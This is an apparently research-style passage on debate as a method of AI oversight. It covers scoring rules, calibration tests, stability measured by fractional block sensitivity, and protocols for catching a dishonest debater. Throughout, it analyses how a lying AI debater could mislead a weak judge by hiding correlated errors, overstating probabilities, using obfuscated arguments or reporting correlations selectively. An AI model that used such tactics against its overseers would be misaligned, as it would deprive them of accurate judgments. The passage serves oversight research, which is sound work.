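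If some joint distribution fits these numbers, every course has exactly one slot in every possible case, because its three subclaims exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1. Each case is then a timetable without clashes. Conversely, rotating the slots in one such timetable gives two more, and assigning each of the three a probability of 1/3 produces the stated numbers. So the numbers are consistent exactly when a timetable without clashes exists, and nobody knows a fast way to decide that for every large school. The same argument applies when a debater states conditional probabilities, such as a 0% chance that one course has the morning slot given that a clashing course has it.

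The judge can make the debater prove that the stated probabilities are consistent. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if m stated probabilities fit any joint distribution, they fit one with at most m + 1 possible cases. A debater who states the marginals of 100 subclaims and the probabilities of all their pairs has made 5,050 statements. The debater can prove that these fit together by listing at most 5,051 cases with their probabilities, and the judge then only has to add up the probabilities of the relevant cases for each statement. An opponent who thinks the numbers are inconsistent generally has no equally short proof, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

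The difficulty of testing also depends on the form of the statements. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast test for cases where the stated pairs link the subclaims in a tree, so that no path of pairs leads back to its starting point. The chain of conditional probabilities in the 2020 rule is even easier to test, because any numbers between 0% and 100% fit some joint distribution.

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be false. The claim that all the steps are independent is consistent with any set of marginals, and it was the false claim in both audits. Even correct probabilities can be hard to use. Kaski and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of single events and pairs are known to be consistent, finding the best bounds on the chance that at least one event occurs is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the timetable problem. A judge who had every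 pair probability right might therefore be unable to work out how much the conclusion's probability could still vary.

### Scoring a joint forecast

The judge could score the whole joint forecast against the outcomes instead of looking for a contradiction or a telltale double failure. The log score responds strongly to a hidden shared failure. If two subclaims fail together 1% of the time, the truthful debater's average penalty on the pair is 0.056, and claiming independence doubles it. If the flaws are exclusive, so that no two of 100 steps are flawed together, claiming independence adds only 0.0001 to a penalty of 0.112.

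Weather forecasters often cannot use the log score, because they describe a joint forecast by a set of simulated outcomes and have no formula for its probabilities. A common substitute is the energy score,

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are two independent simulated ones, and the bars measure distance. The first term rewards simulations that land near the outcome, and the second keeps forecasters from understating their uncertainty. The energy score is strictly proper.

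The energy score responds only weakly to a wrong correlation, however. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, calculated the penalty for normally distributed quantities. If two quantities always move together and the forecaster treats them as independent, the expected score worsens by only 7.4%. With more quantities, the figure stays below 15%. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecaster states 0.4, the score worsens by less than 2%. Pinson and Tastu note that this gives forecasters little reason to stop assuming independence. Subclaims are true or false, so these figures don't carry over directly, but the pattern does. For the pair of subclaims that fail together 1% of the time, the lie that doubles the log penalty worsens the energy score by 0.8%.

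*Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (Scheuerer and Hamill, 2015) proposed a score that concentrates on dependence. The variogram score compares the actual size of the difference between each pair of quantities with the size the forecast predicted. In simulations and in wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado, it distinguished right from wrong correlations much better than the energy score.

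Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. When subclaims are either true or false, the difference between two of them is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree, so the only part of the forecast that affects the score is the probability that each pair disagrees. A debater who says that every subclaim is certainly true therefore gets the same score as one who says that every subclaim is certainly false. A judge can fix this by also scoring the marginals, but the combination still covers only single subclaims and pairs, so it would give the two wirings of the staircase lamp the same score.

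*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such scores detect an error in a record of realistic length, 30 observations. Each error was just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the forecast left out real correlations, the energy and variogram scores detected the error between 11% and 28% of the time, averaged over problems of different sizes. A score of the separate quantities detected it 8% or 9% of the time, little more than the false-alarm rate. To match the log score, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of observations.

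The result depends on how strong the missing correlations are. In a test based on data from solar power plants, Marcotte and colleagues removed all the correlations from a forecast, and both scores detected the error every time. Scoring the quantities separately still detected it only 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

Yi and Seo (2026) found the same contrast at weather stations in South Korea. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, they trained a model to forecast five quantities at each station, including two closely related measures of air pressure. When they kept the marginals but dropped the correlations, the log penalty rose by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, while the energy score changed by less than 1%.

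They also scored the probability of a single joint event, hot and dry weather, which occurred about 0.5% of the time. Replacing the learned correlations changed the Brier score by between −4.2% and +0.7%, so the forecasts without them usually scored slightly better. This can happen under a proper scoring rule because the learned correlations were only estimates. If a judge tests dependence by scoring one rare event, such as the failure of a whole argument, a model whose correlations are better overall can still score worse.

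### Calibration over many combinations

A judge could also ask for the joint forecast to be calibrated. In the strictest sense, this means that whenever the debater states a particular distribution over all the combinations of true and false subclaims, the combinations occur with the stated frequencies. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, show that testing this for k possible outcomes takes a number of samples (here, debates) exponential in k, even if the judge only has to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster from a badly calibrated one. For q subclaims, k is 2^q, the same count that increases the size of the estimator in prover-estimator debate, so ten subclaims give a k of 1,024.

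A cheaper test looks at each outcome separately, and Gopalan and colleagues explain why it is too weak. A program that labels pictures can be calibrated on cats and calibrated on dogs without being calibrated on whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. Suppose it makes four kinds of forecast equally often:

| Stated: cat, dog | Actual: cat, dog | Stated: either | Actual: either |
|---|---|---|---|
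| 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 20%, 40% | 30%, 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 40%, 20% | 50%, 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 40%, 40% | 30%, 30% | 80% | 60% |

When the program assigns a 20% probability to a cat, a cat appears 20% of the time on average, and the same is true for 40% and for dogs. But every sum of the cat and dog probabilities is wrong by 20 percentage points. The probability of a debater's conclusion is also a sum, taken over all the combinations that make the conclusion true, so calibration on each combination doesn't guarantee calibration on the conclusion.

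Gopalan and colleagues propose an intermediate notion, which requires the stated probability of every set of outcomes to be close to a calibrated one. Testing it takes about k^(c/α) samples, where k is the number of outcomes, α is the tolerated error and c is a constant. For a fixed α, this is polynomial in k, but q subclaims have k = 2^q outcomes, so the number of samples is still exponential in the number of subclaims. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no test of this notion can scale polynomially in both k and 1/α.

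Later results improve on this in special cases. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) uses a more lenient measure of error that gives less weight to rarely made forecasts, so it can use a set of possible forecasts that grows polynomially in k instead of exponentially. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) gives better bounds when the true distributions vary in only a few directions. To rely on those bounds in debate, a judge would first have to establish that a few common causes explain most of the dependence between subclaims. Gopalan and Hu still listed efficient and meaningful calibration over many outcomes as an open question in 2025.

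A debater could pass such a test without knowing anything, as was already true for single probabilities. In *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) give a method that makes a forecaster calibrated over d outcomes, whatever outcomes occur, just by suitably averaging past ones. Older methods needed a number of rounds exponential in d. This one, like a slightly earlier method by Peng, needs roughly d^(1/ε²) rounds to bring the average error down to ε. They also prove that, when d is large enough, every method needs a number of rounds exponential in some power of 1/ε.

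To reach a verdict, the judge needs calibration only on the set of combinations that make the claim true under the aggregation rule. Testing that takes no more debates than testing any other single probability, but the judge again has to know whether the claim was true.

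## Accepting only arguments that hidden dependence cannot overturn

A judge who lacks the resources to test for dependence can instead reject arguments in which dependence could matter much. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies hold up. If a debater argues that all 99 do, 50 of them would have to be wrong at once to change the conclusion, whereas a single wrong study would change it if the debater argues that only 50 do. The judge can see that the second argument is fragile without checking any study or knowing how the studies' errors are correlated.

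Stability measures this fragility. A joint distribution over an argument's subclaims has marginals within e of the truth if it gives each true subclaim a probability of at least 1 − e and each false one at most e. The argument is stable with factor ρ if every such distribution puts the conclusion's probability within ρe of the truth, however the subclaims depend on one another.

Prover-estimator debate relies on this factor to catch a dishonest estimator. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0%. With ρ = 4, its probabilities for the subclaims can be consistent with that 0% only if at least one of them is off by at least 25 percentage points. The error can shrink to 6.25 points at the next level and to 0.4 points by the fourth. The stakes grow fourfold at each level, which offsets the shrinking error, so an honest prover who follows the largest error loses nothing.

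### What the correction of July 2026 changed

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability through conditional probabilities. They asked how far the conclusion could move if the estimator's probability for each subclaim had to be close to the truth after every possible pattern of earlier outcomes. The July 2026 version considers every estimator whose marginals are close to the truth. This group is much larger, because a joint distribution can have nearly correct marginals and badly wrong conditionals. The table gives three things an estimator might state about 99 studies that are all correct, so the right figure in every column is 100%.

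| What the estimator states | Each study is right | Study 2 is right, given that study 1 is wrong | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 90% | 90% | almost 100% |
| A random 50 fail together 19.8% of the time, otherwise none | 90% | 50% | 80.2% |
| They all fail together, or none does | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The marginals are off by 10 points in every case. With a tolerance of about 10 points, the 2025 definition included the estimator who claims independence but excluded the two who claim shared failures, because their conditional probabilities are off by 50 and 100 points. The argument therefore counted as almost perfectly stable. Under the 2026 definition, the conclusion can move by 19.8 points, about twice the error in the marginals.

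The old definition suited the old rules, which passed down a conditional probability and so penalized an honest estimator for stating dependence correctly. The 2025 proof does not account for this because one of its steps is wrong. The protocol draws the outcomes of the earlier subclaims from the estimator's distribution, and the estimator's number for the next subclaim depends on those draws. But when the proof compares that number with the truth, it treats the drawn outcomes as the true ones. In the earlier example with two subclaims, the proof's formula gives the prover an average gain of 0, but the actual average gain is 0.5.

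Carrying down a marginal probability instead repairs the proof, because a marginal doesn't depend on the draws. But the prover can then challenge only marginals, so an honest prover is safe only if nearly correct marginals guarantee a nearly correct conclusion. The rule change therefore also required a new definition of stability.

The new condition is harder to meet. The 2025 theorem assumed a factor of 1/2, which means that the error in the claim is half the error in the subclaims. When only the marginals are limited, the factor is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion can change at all. If reversing some set of answers would flip the conclusion, a distribution that reverses exactly that set with probability e moves each marginal by at most e and the conclusion by e. In a June 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where somebody who gives each subclaim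 90% should give the claim, say, 95%. That is reasonable if the subclaims fail more or less independently, but if they all fail together, the claim is only 90% likely.

### A linear program for the worst dependence

The corrected factor is fractional block sensitivity, a measure already used in query complexity, the study of how many of a function's inputs you must look up to know its value. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, a 2026 paper in that field, credits the definition to Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, and a closely related measure to Aaronson.

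To define it, fix an answer, true or false, for every subclaim. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in the set, and no others, changes the conclusion. Give every sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

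maximize the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks, such that, for every subclaim i, the sum of w(B) over the blocks containing i is at most 1.

These weights are rescaled probabilities. Suppose the fixed answers are the true ones and each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, under any joint distribution. Each sensitive block B then gets a weight equal to the probability that exactly the answers in B are wrong, divided by e. These weights respect all the limits, so they add up to at most the fractional block sensitivity. The conclusion is wrong only when the wrong answers form a sensitive block, so its probability of being wrong is at most e times the fractional block sensitivity. Multiplying the best weights by e gives a joint distribution that reaches this bound, unless the bound exceeds 100%.

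The table applies this to four arguments with e = 1%. The last column gives the error allowed in each marginal if the conclusion must stay within 10 points of the truth.

| Argument | Fractional block sensitivity | Conclusion wrong, worst dependence | Conclusion wrong, independent errors | Error allowed per subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 steps, all must hold, all true | 99 | 99% | 63% | 0.1% |
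| Majority of 99, exactly 50 true | 50 | 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Majority of 99, 66 true | 3.9 | 3.9% | about 1 in 10¹⁹ | 2.6% |
| Majority of 99, all true | 2.0 | 2.0% | practically never | 5.1% |

Each of the 99 steps is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1. The worst dependence is the familiar one, where flaws exclude one another. When exactly 50 studies are true, each of those 50 is a block by itself. The figure for independent errors is only 27% because some of the 49 false studies may be mistaken for true ones and cancel an error.

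With 66 true studies, at least 17 have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each marginal has an error of 1%, the worst case is that exactly 17 are wrong together 3.9% of the time. When two thirds of a very large number of studies are true, the conclusion can change up to 4% of the time, four times the error in each marginal.

Assuming independence understates the risk for the 99 steps by a factor of less than two. For the majority with 66 true studies, it understates the risk by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but the worst case is only 3.9%. A judge who accepts the majority argument doesn't need to know whether the studies share a database, as long as each study really is 99% reliable.

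Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop studies one at a time to see how much the overall result changes. Dropping single studies would reveal how fragile a majority of 50 is, but it would find no weakness in a majority of 66, because no single study decides the outcome there. Fractional block sensitivity also accounts for larger groups that could fail together.

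Another way to calculate the same number is to minimize the sum of weights tᵢ on the subclaims, while keeping the total weight of every sensitive block at least 1. With 66 true studies, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two calculations as packing the blocks and hitting them. The two calculations always give the same answer because they are dual linear programs.

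The weights on subclaims show where an argument is vulnerable. Suppose a claim requires a database to be accurate and most of nine analyses of it to be sound, and all ten subclaims are true. The database gets a weight of 1, because an error there alone defeats the claim. Each analysis gets 1/5, because five must fail together to defeat it. The weights sum to 2.8, and the database accounts for more than a third of that.

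Stability weakens with every level of the argument. If each split can multiply an error by up to ρ, an error of e in the bottom statements can move the top conclusion by up to ρᵈe after d levels. With ρ = 4 and four levels, the overall factor is 256, so a judge who misjudges each bottom statement 0.1% of the time could get the conclusion wrong in up to 26% of cases if the mistakes coincide in the worst way.

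### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The protocol of Li and colleagues, published in October 2026, makes instability a reason to lose. Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregation rule, the number of levels d and a limit ρ. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The debater answers the question yes or no.
2. The debater splits the claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these answers into the debater's answer to the claim, the debater loses.
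3. The opponent calculates the fractional block sensitivity at the debater's answers. If it is above ρ, the debater loses.
4. Otherwise the opponent draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ. The debater now has to defend the answer to that subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels, the judge checks the last answer. The debater wins if it is right.

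Suppose the debater's answer to the claim is wrong. Then at least one of the answers to the subclaims must also be wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Reversing exactly the wrong answers would correct the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights sum to at most ρ, so the opponent draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

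In the earlier example of a debater who falsely says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, this is the 1/4 chance of exposing the lie. With 66 papers out of 99, at least 17 of the 66 answers are false, and the chance is 17/66, or 26%. If the debater says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, only one of the 50 answers may be false. The opponent would have to check all 50, so it objects instead.

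Over d levels, each debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false answer, so the number of debates needed is on the order of ρᵈ. With ρ = 4, four levels and 99 subclaims per split, the full tree has about 96 million statements at the bottom, but each debate has at least a 1/256 chance of exposing a false answer, so 766 debates expose it with at least 95% probability. An honest debater wins every debate if it can answer every subclaim correctly and find splits within the limit.

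A debater gains nothing by making errors more or less likely to occur together, because the guarantee covers every possible set of wrong answers and dependence only affects how often each set occurs. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, unlike the protection in prover-estimator debate.

The protocol blocks obfuscated arguments in the same way. A debater who claims that a number is prime because none of 100 intervals contains a divisor makes an argument with a sensitivity of 100. At ρ = 4, the opponent wins by pointing this out. The opponent doesn't have to find the interval with the divisor, or even know that the number isn't prime. Li and colleagues contrast this with the original 2018 debate proposal, in which the opponent had to identify the false subclaim.

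Calculating the sensitivity can still take work. The linear program for the weights tᵢ has one constraint for each sensitive block, and q subclaims can have almost 2^q sensitive blocks. For a majority rule, symmetry gives the answer immediately, but an irregular rule with many subclaims could be slow to check.

Nobody states a probability in this protocol, so there is no scoring rule for debaters to exploit. But a debater who is 70% sure of a subclaim cannot say so, and accidental mistakes can then decide more debates than lies do. With ρ = 4 and four levels, for example, the rules guarantee only that a lie is exposed in one of every 256 debates (0.4%), while a debater might make these mistakes in 1% of the bottom statements.

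The aggregation rule also has to be right. Li and colleagues require that people be able to verify easily that true answers to the subclaims would settle the claim. A debater who proposes a split that fails this test loses. Stability does not protect a judge who wrongly accepts "most studies report a benefit" as proof that a drug works.

### Why a cheaper check is impossible

Li and colleagues prove that no better protocol could expose false answers with far fewer questions to the judge, if asking questions is the only way to learn what the judge thinks. Their proof holds even when the checker can see the whole tree, has the help of an honest opponent and can talk with the debater without limit. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker who asks m questions, some other set of answers by the judge would reverse the conclusion but change the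 checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ.

A checker who wants to be right at least 95% of the time under both sets of answers must therefore ask at least 0.9ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and four levels, that is 231 questions. By comparison, the method above uses 766 debates, each of which ends in one question.

The proof uses the worst dependence to hide the error. It starts with the best block weights w(B) for the whole tree, which add up to at least ρᵈ, and draws a block with probability proportional to its weight. Each bottom statement is in the drawn block with probability at most 1/ρᵈ, so m questions touch the block with probability at most m/ρᵈ. This bound is an average over blocks, so there is at least one block that the questions touch with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If the judge's answers in two cases differ only inside that block, a checker who misses it sees the same answers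 in both.

Fractional block sensitivity thus determines both how far hidden dependence can move a conclusion and how many questions it takes to check it. A judge who rejects sensitive arguments loses only arguments that would have taken many questions to check anyway.

The lower bound assumes that the statements at the bottom of the tree are all different, since one question would settle a hundred copies of the same statement. It also assumes that the judge is a "black box", which a checker can question but not look inside. Classical results in complexity theory give much stronger verification of ordinary computer programs by using their code. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that this would work for human judgment. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way would help, or whether the opponent could exploit the limits on the debater's computing power.

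Verification with a single AI system faces a similar restriction. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have one untrusted system prove to a weak verifier that it correctly carried out a long computation that includes questions to a person or a database. They cite an earlier proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. One of their solutions is to accept only "robust" computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers changes.

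Robustness guarantees a low fractional block sensitivity. If a result stays the same when up to 5% of the answers are wrong, every sensitive block contains more than 5% of the answers, so the sensitivity is below 20. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by asking a question in several phrasings, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but not against a shared bias.

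### True arguments that the rule refuses

A correct proof with 99 steps is as sensitive as a false one. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a debater who offers it as a single split loses at any limit below 99, although every step is true. Prover-estimator debate allows the same argument, but a dishonest estimator can defeat it by lowering its probability for each step by about one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rules out some delicate but correct arguments. They regard this as a loss of usefulness, not of safety, because an honest estimator is protected whether or not the prover's argument is stable.

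Li and colleagues call the restriction natural for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgment. They write that we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on such judgment at every step and that one mistake would overturn. This is persuasive for a literature review decided by 50 papers to 49, but less so for mathematics, where people rightly trust long chains of reasoning because they can make each step nearly certain. A computer can check every step of a fully formal proof, so the proof's sensitivity to a single mistake doesn't matter.

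Barnes raised the problem of long chains in 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Another reader had asked for a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition was "pretty strong" because it required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. He said this ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness (how small the argument is). The important factor is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about which debater is dishonest.

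In reply, Irving didn't dispute that such arguments were excluded. Irving listed three requirements: stability, compactness and the prover's ability to answer the subclaims correctly. Without the last requirement, Irving wrote, a trick would make stability easy to obtain. Mathematicians can extend a yes-or-no problem to a polynomial over a finite field, whose value at one point can be worked out from its values at many other points. Each group of other points then serves as a separate piece of evidence for the original answer. But the debaters would have to know the polynomial's values at all those artificial points, and those values can be far harder to find than the original answer.

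Barnes's description was accurate for the 2025 definition, which used a factor below 1. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it no longer excludes short chains. At ρ = 4, a claim may depend on four subclaims that must all hold. A debater can then present a 256-step proof as four levels of four-way splits, and the opponent has no grounds to object at any level. But if one step is false, a debate reaches it with probability 1/256, no better than picking a step at random. Debate therefore makes long chains no faster to check, and Barnes's point about the speed of gathering evidence still holds.

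An argument that a claim is false can sometimes be much more stable than an argument that it is true. Under the "all must hold" rule, if a debater says that a 99-step proof fails and correctly names the false step, the argument has a sensitivity of 1, because the conclusion changes only if the answer about that step is reversed. A debater who knows that the proof fails but not where cannot use this argument and has to look for another, such as a quick test showing that the number in question isn't prime.

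It is unknown how often true claims have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle the question. Barnes thought it was easy to find true claims without stable arguments, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that translates between two languages without having learned from paired examples. Such cases might be rare, though. Barnes also found it plausible that the honest debaters in the early experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

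Barnes also described a more ambitious goal, a protocol that would accept some unstable arguments. It would have to distinguish cases where the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw from cases where they could not. Debaters can do this in the argument for a primality test, because their mathematical concepts let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have nothing comparable in the argument that splits the possible divisors into intervals. The stability requirement treats the two arguments alike if they have the same shape, because it depends only on the aggregation rule and the answers, not on what the debaters know.

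Jacob Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that argument.

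## Letting the opponent argue about dependence

A stability limit rejects some good arguments, such as the 300-step calculation by one program, because it ignores how the subclaims are related. Another approach is to treat "these studies are independent" or "these steps are either all correct or all wrong" as a claim that one debater must defend and the other may attack. The 2020 debate rules already included two tools for this.

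### The added question

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make only correct claims and still mislead the judge about what they implied together. Because the debate follows one claim at a time, the honest debater could not object to the combination. The researchers therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given all the questions and answers in that round. A debater who disputes none of the individual claims can choose to debate that question next.

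Suppose nine studies report that a drug works, and all nine use the same faulty database. The honest opponent accepts that each study reports a benefit, chooses the added question and argues that the database is wrong. The judge can open the papers to confirm that the studies share the database, and the debaters can then argue about one database instead of nine studies.

The opponent may not get the chance to argue about dependence. To stop debaters from going in circles, Barnes and Christiano deduct a small part of the score from a debater who chooses the next branch. If both debaters accept the deduction, a random draw decides who chooses. A dishonest debater can therefore accept it to steer the debate into one of the studies, and if the opponent also accepts it, the dishonest debater will still win the draw half the time.

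The added question also lets the opponent answer the four-step formal logic argument. The opponent doesn't know which step is false but can go through the possible cases for the statements A, B and C and show that no two steps are ever false together. The judge can verify this without knowing anything about A, B or C. If each step has a 25% chance of being false and no two can be false together, the chances add up to 100%, so the argument certainly contains a flaw. A debater who states the correct marginal probabilities can no longer claim that the steps are either all true or all false.

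The debater could respond by overstating each step's marginal probability. To make the conclusion look 90% likely, the stated chances of a flaw in each step must add up to only 10%. With four steps, that means giving each step 97.5% instead of 75%, which adds 0.38 to the average log penalty per step. With 1,024 steps, making the conclusion look 90% likely adds only 0.0014 per step, too little for a judge to notice in a few debates.

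### Reasons the judge cannot follow

The opponent could prove that the flaws exclude one another only because the steps were written in formal logic. In an argument about physics, an honest debater may be sure that some step is false but have no such proof. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater then start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the debater's reasons for thinking so might be hard to defend. An expert who has solved many physics problems may just feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean.

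An argument can succeed even if it looks suspicious to the expert, because the expert has to explain the suspicion to the judge. According to the same reply, debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning.

### Questioning a saved copy

The other tool is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which branch the debate has followed since. If the answers conflict, the opponent can quote them to the judge. In experiments with people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer instead.

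This makes it harder to change one's account of dependence to suit the moment. Suppose a debater gives each of nine studies a 20% chance of being wrong. If study 1 turns out to be right, the debater would like this to count in favour of the others, but if it turns out to be wrong, the debater would like it not to count against them. The opponent asks one copy about study 2 on the assumption that study 1 is right, and the copy gives it a 5% chance of being wrong. Another copy, asked to assume that study 1 is wrong, says 20%. Together these answers imply that study 2 is wrong in

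80% × 5% + 20% × 20% = 8%

of cases, which contradicts the original 20%.

A debater who says 20% both times has consistently treated the nine studies as independent, even if they all use the same database. Cross-examination therefore catches improvised lies better than prepared ones. The opponent can still force a debater to make a prepared lie more specific. If a debater says that 64 steps are either all right or all wrong, the opponent can ask several copies of that debater what would make all the steps fail at once. The copies must name the same cause, and the debaters can then argue about whether it exists.

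Prover-estimator debate dropped counterarguments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists restoring them as an open problem. Ideally, a new protocol would also include cross-examination and keep the existing protection against obfuscated arguments.

### Debating whether evidence is independent

Besides asking how to test for independence in a given topic, AISI poses four other questions about the independence of evidence:

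- How can we tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent? The answer may differ between engineering, mathematics and science, and between experimental data and abstract argument.
- Which notion of independence does a proof about an oversight method need? A different one from the s-supported condition might also make arguments stable.

- Can oversight methods such as debate settle questions about independence recursively? Special methods might be more efficient for questions of this kind.
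- Would oversight methods built on Bayesian inference need less independence?

The recursive approach leads to a regress. Suppose a debater argues that nine studies are independent because their authors never worked together, their funders differ and their data come from different hospitals. All three facts might come from one registry that a drug company filled in. The debater can offer evidence that the registry is reliable, but that evidence may have a common source too.

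A simple calculation suggests that dependence matters less at each further level, as long as the levels fail separately. If the nine studies are each 80% reliable, the majority is wrong 2% of the time when they are independent and 20% when they all fail together. Suppose the judge decides which case applies by a majority of three pieces of evidence, each also 80% reliable, and concludes that the studies are independent. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and the overall risk of a wrong conclusion is 3.8%. If they always fail together, it is right 80% of the time, and the risk is 5.6%. This increase is less than half, compared with the tenfold increase that dependence between the studies can cause.

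This reassurance disappears if one cause affects both levels. If the company that corrupted the database also filled in the registry, the judge will believe the studies are independent in exactly the cases where they all fail. The risk is then 20% again, although the judge thinks it is 2%.

The regress is also less of a problem for a debater who alleges dependence. That debater can show that two studies use the same database with one fact that the judge can check. A debater who claims that the studies are independent has to rule out every possible shared source of error, and the judge has to decide when the search has gone far enough.

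### Assuming independence until someone objects

The judge needs a default assumption for when the debaters have nothing more to say about dependence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study a default that mathematicians often use. If we can estimate the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. If somebody later points out a relation, we revise the estimate.

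Prime numbers provide an example. Near 10,000, about 11% of whole numbers are prime. If we treat the primality of x and x + 1 as independent, we would expect both to be prime about 1.2% of the time. But one of the two is always even, so they can't both be prime when x is above 2, and the estimate falls to zero. For x and x + 2, the estimate rises, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 1.6%.

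An honest opponent needs the objection about x and x + 1 to argue against exclusive flaws. The objection shows that at least one of the two statements is false without identifying which, and anybody can follow it.

Christiano and colleagues also quote a rule by the mathematician Terence Tao for what to do after such an objection. If a known cause explains the correlation and we suspect no other, we should treat the events as independent once we account for that cause. Suppose an opponent shows that nine studies share a database that has a 10% chance of being faulty, and that a fault makes them all wrong. Each study still has a 20% chance of being wrong overall, so its chance of being wrong when the database is sound must be about 11%. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority has a 10.1% chance of being wrong, up from 2% before the objection.

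Christiano and colleagues want to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and a set of arguments, and return a best guess that further arguments could change. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but know of no estimator with all six. So a judge who follows the presumption today has to decide informally which objections are good.

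### Reporting only the helpful correlations

A valid argument can make an estimate worse, and a debater can choose arguments for that purpose. In an example by Christiano and colleagues, three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 moves the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has made the guess worse.

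An opponent who reports facts for the other side doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose a total has 300 terms, of which 100 are worth +2 and 200 are worth −1, so the total is 0. A judge counts each unknown term as 0, the average value. Two debaters take turns revealing a term, one to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. Each pair of turns raises the estimate by 1, so after 200 turns the estimate is +100, even though the debaters reported every term correctly. Christiano and colleagues prove a stronger version with an infinite sum, where the estimate grows without limit while the true total is finite.

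A debate about dependence could go wrong in the same way if one debater has a few large correlations to report and the other has many small ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the judge would have to consider how the arguments were selected. For example, if a debater searched hard for a common cause and found only a weak one, that is some evidence that no stronger one exists. They think the problem may be limited to "poorly behaved" quantities, but cannot yet say exactly which those are.

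Selective reporting can even make the default assumption of independence impossible. Suppose three studies are each wrong 20% of the time, studies 1 and 2 are both wrong 18% of the time, and so are studies 2 and 3. Nobody reports how often studies 1 and 3 are both wrong, so a judge who assumes independence expects 4%. The figure must be at least 16%, because studies 1 and 3 are each wrong in 90% of the cases where study 2 is wrong, and so are both wrong in at least 80% of those cases. Tao's rule gives 16.25%. Christiano and colleagues report the same problem with their own algorithm, which sets unreported correlations to zero and sometimes gives a negative average for a squared number. They don't know how to avoid this efficiently when the correlations involve larger groups.

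*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A judge whose default is regularly wrong in one direction should therefore correct it, even in a debate where nobody objects.

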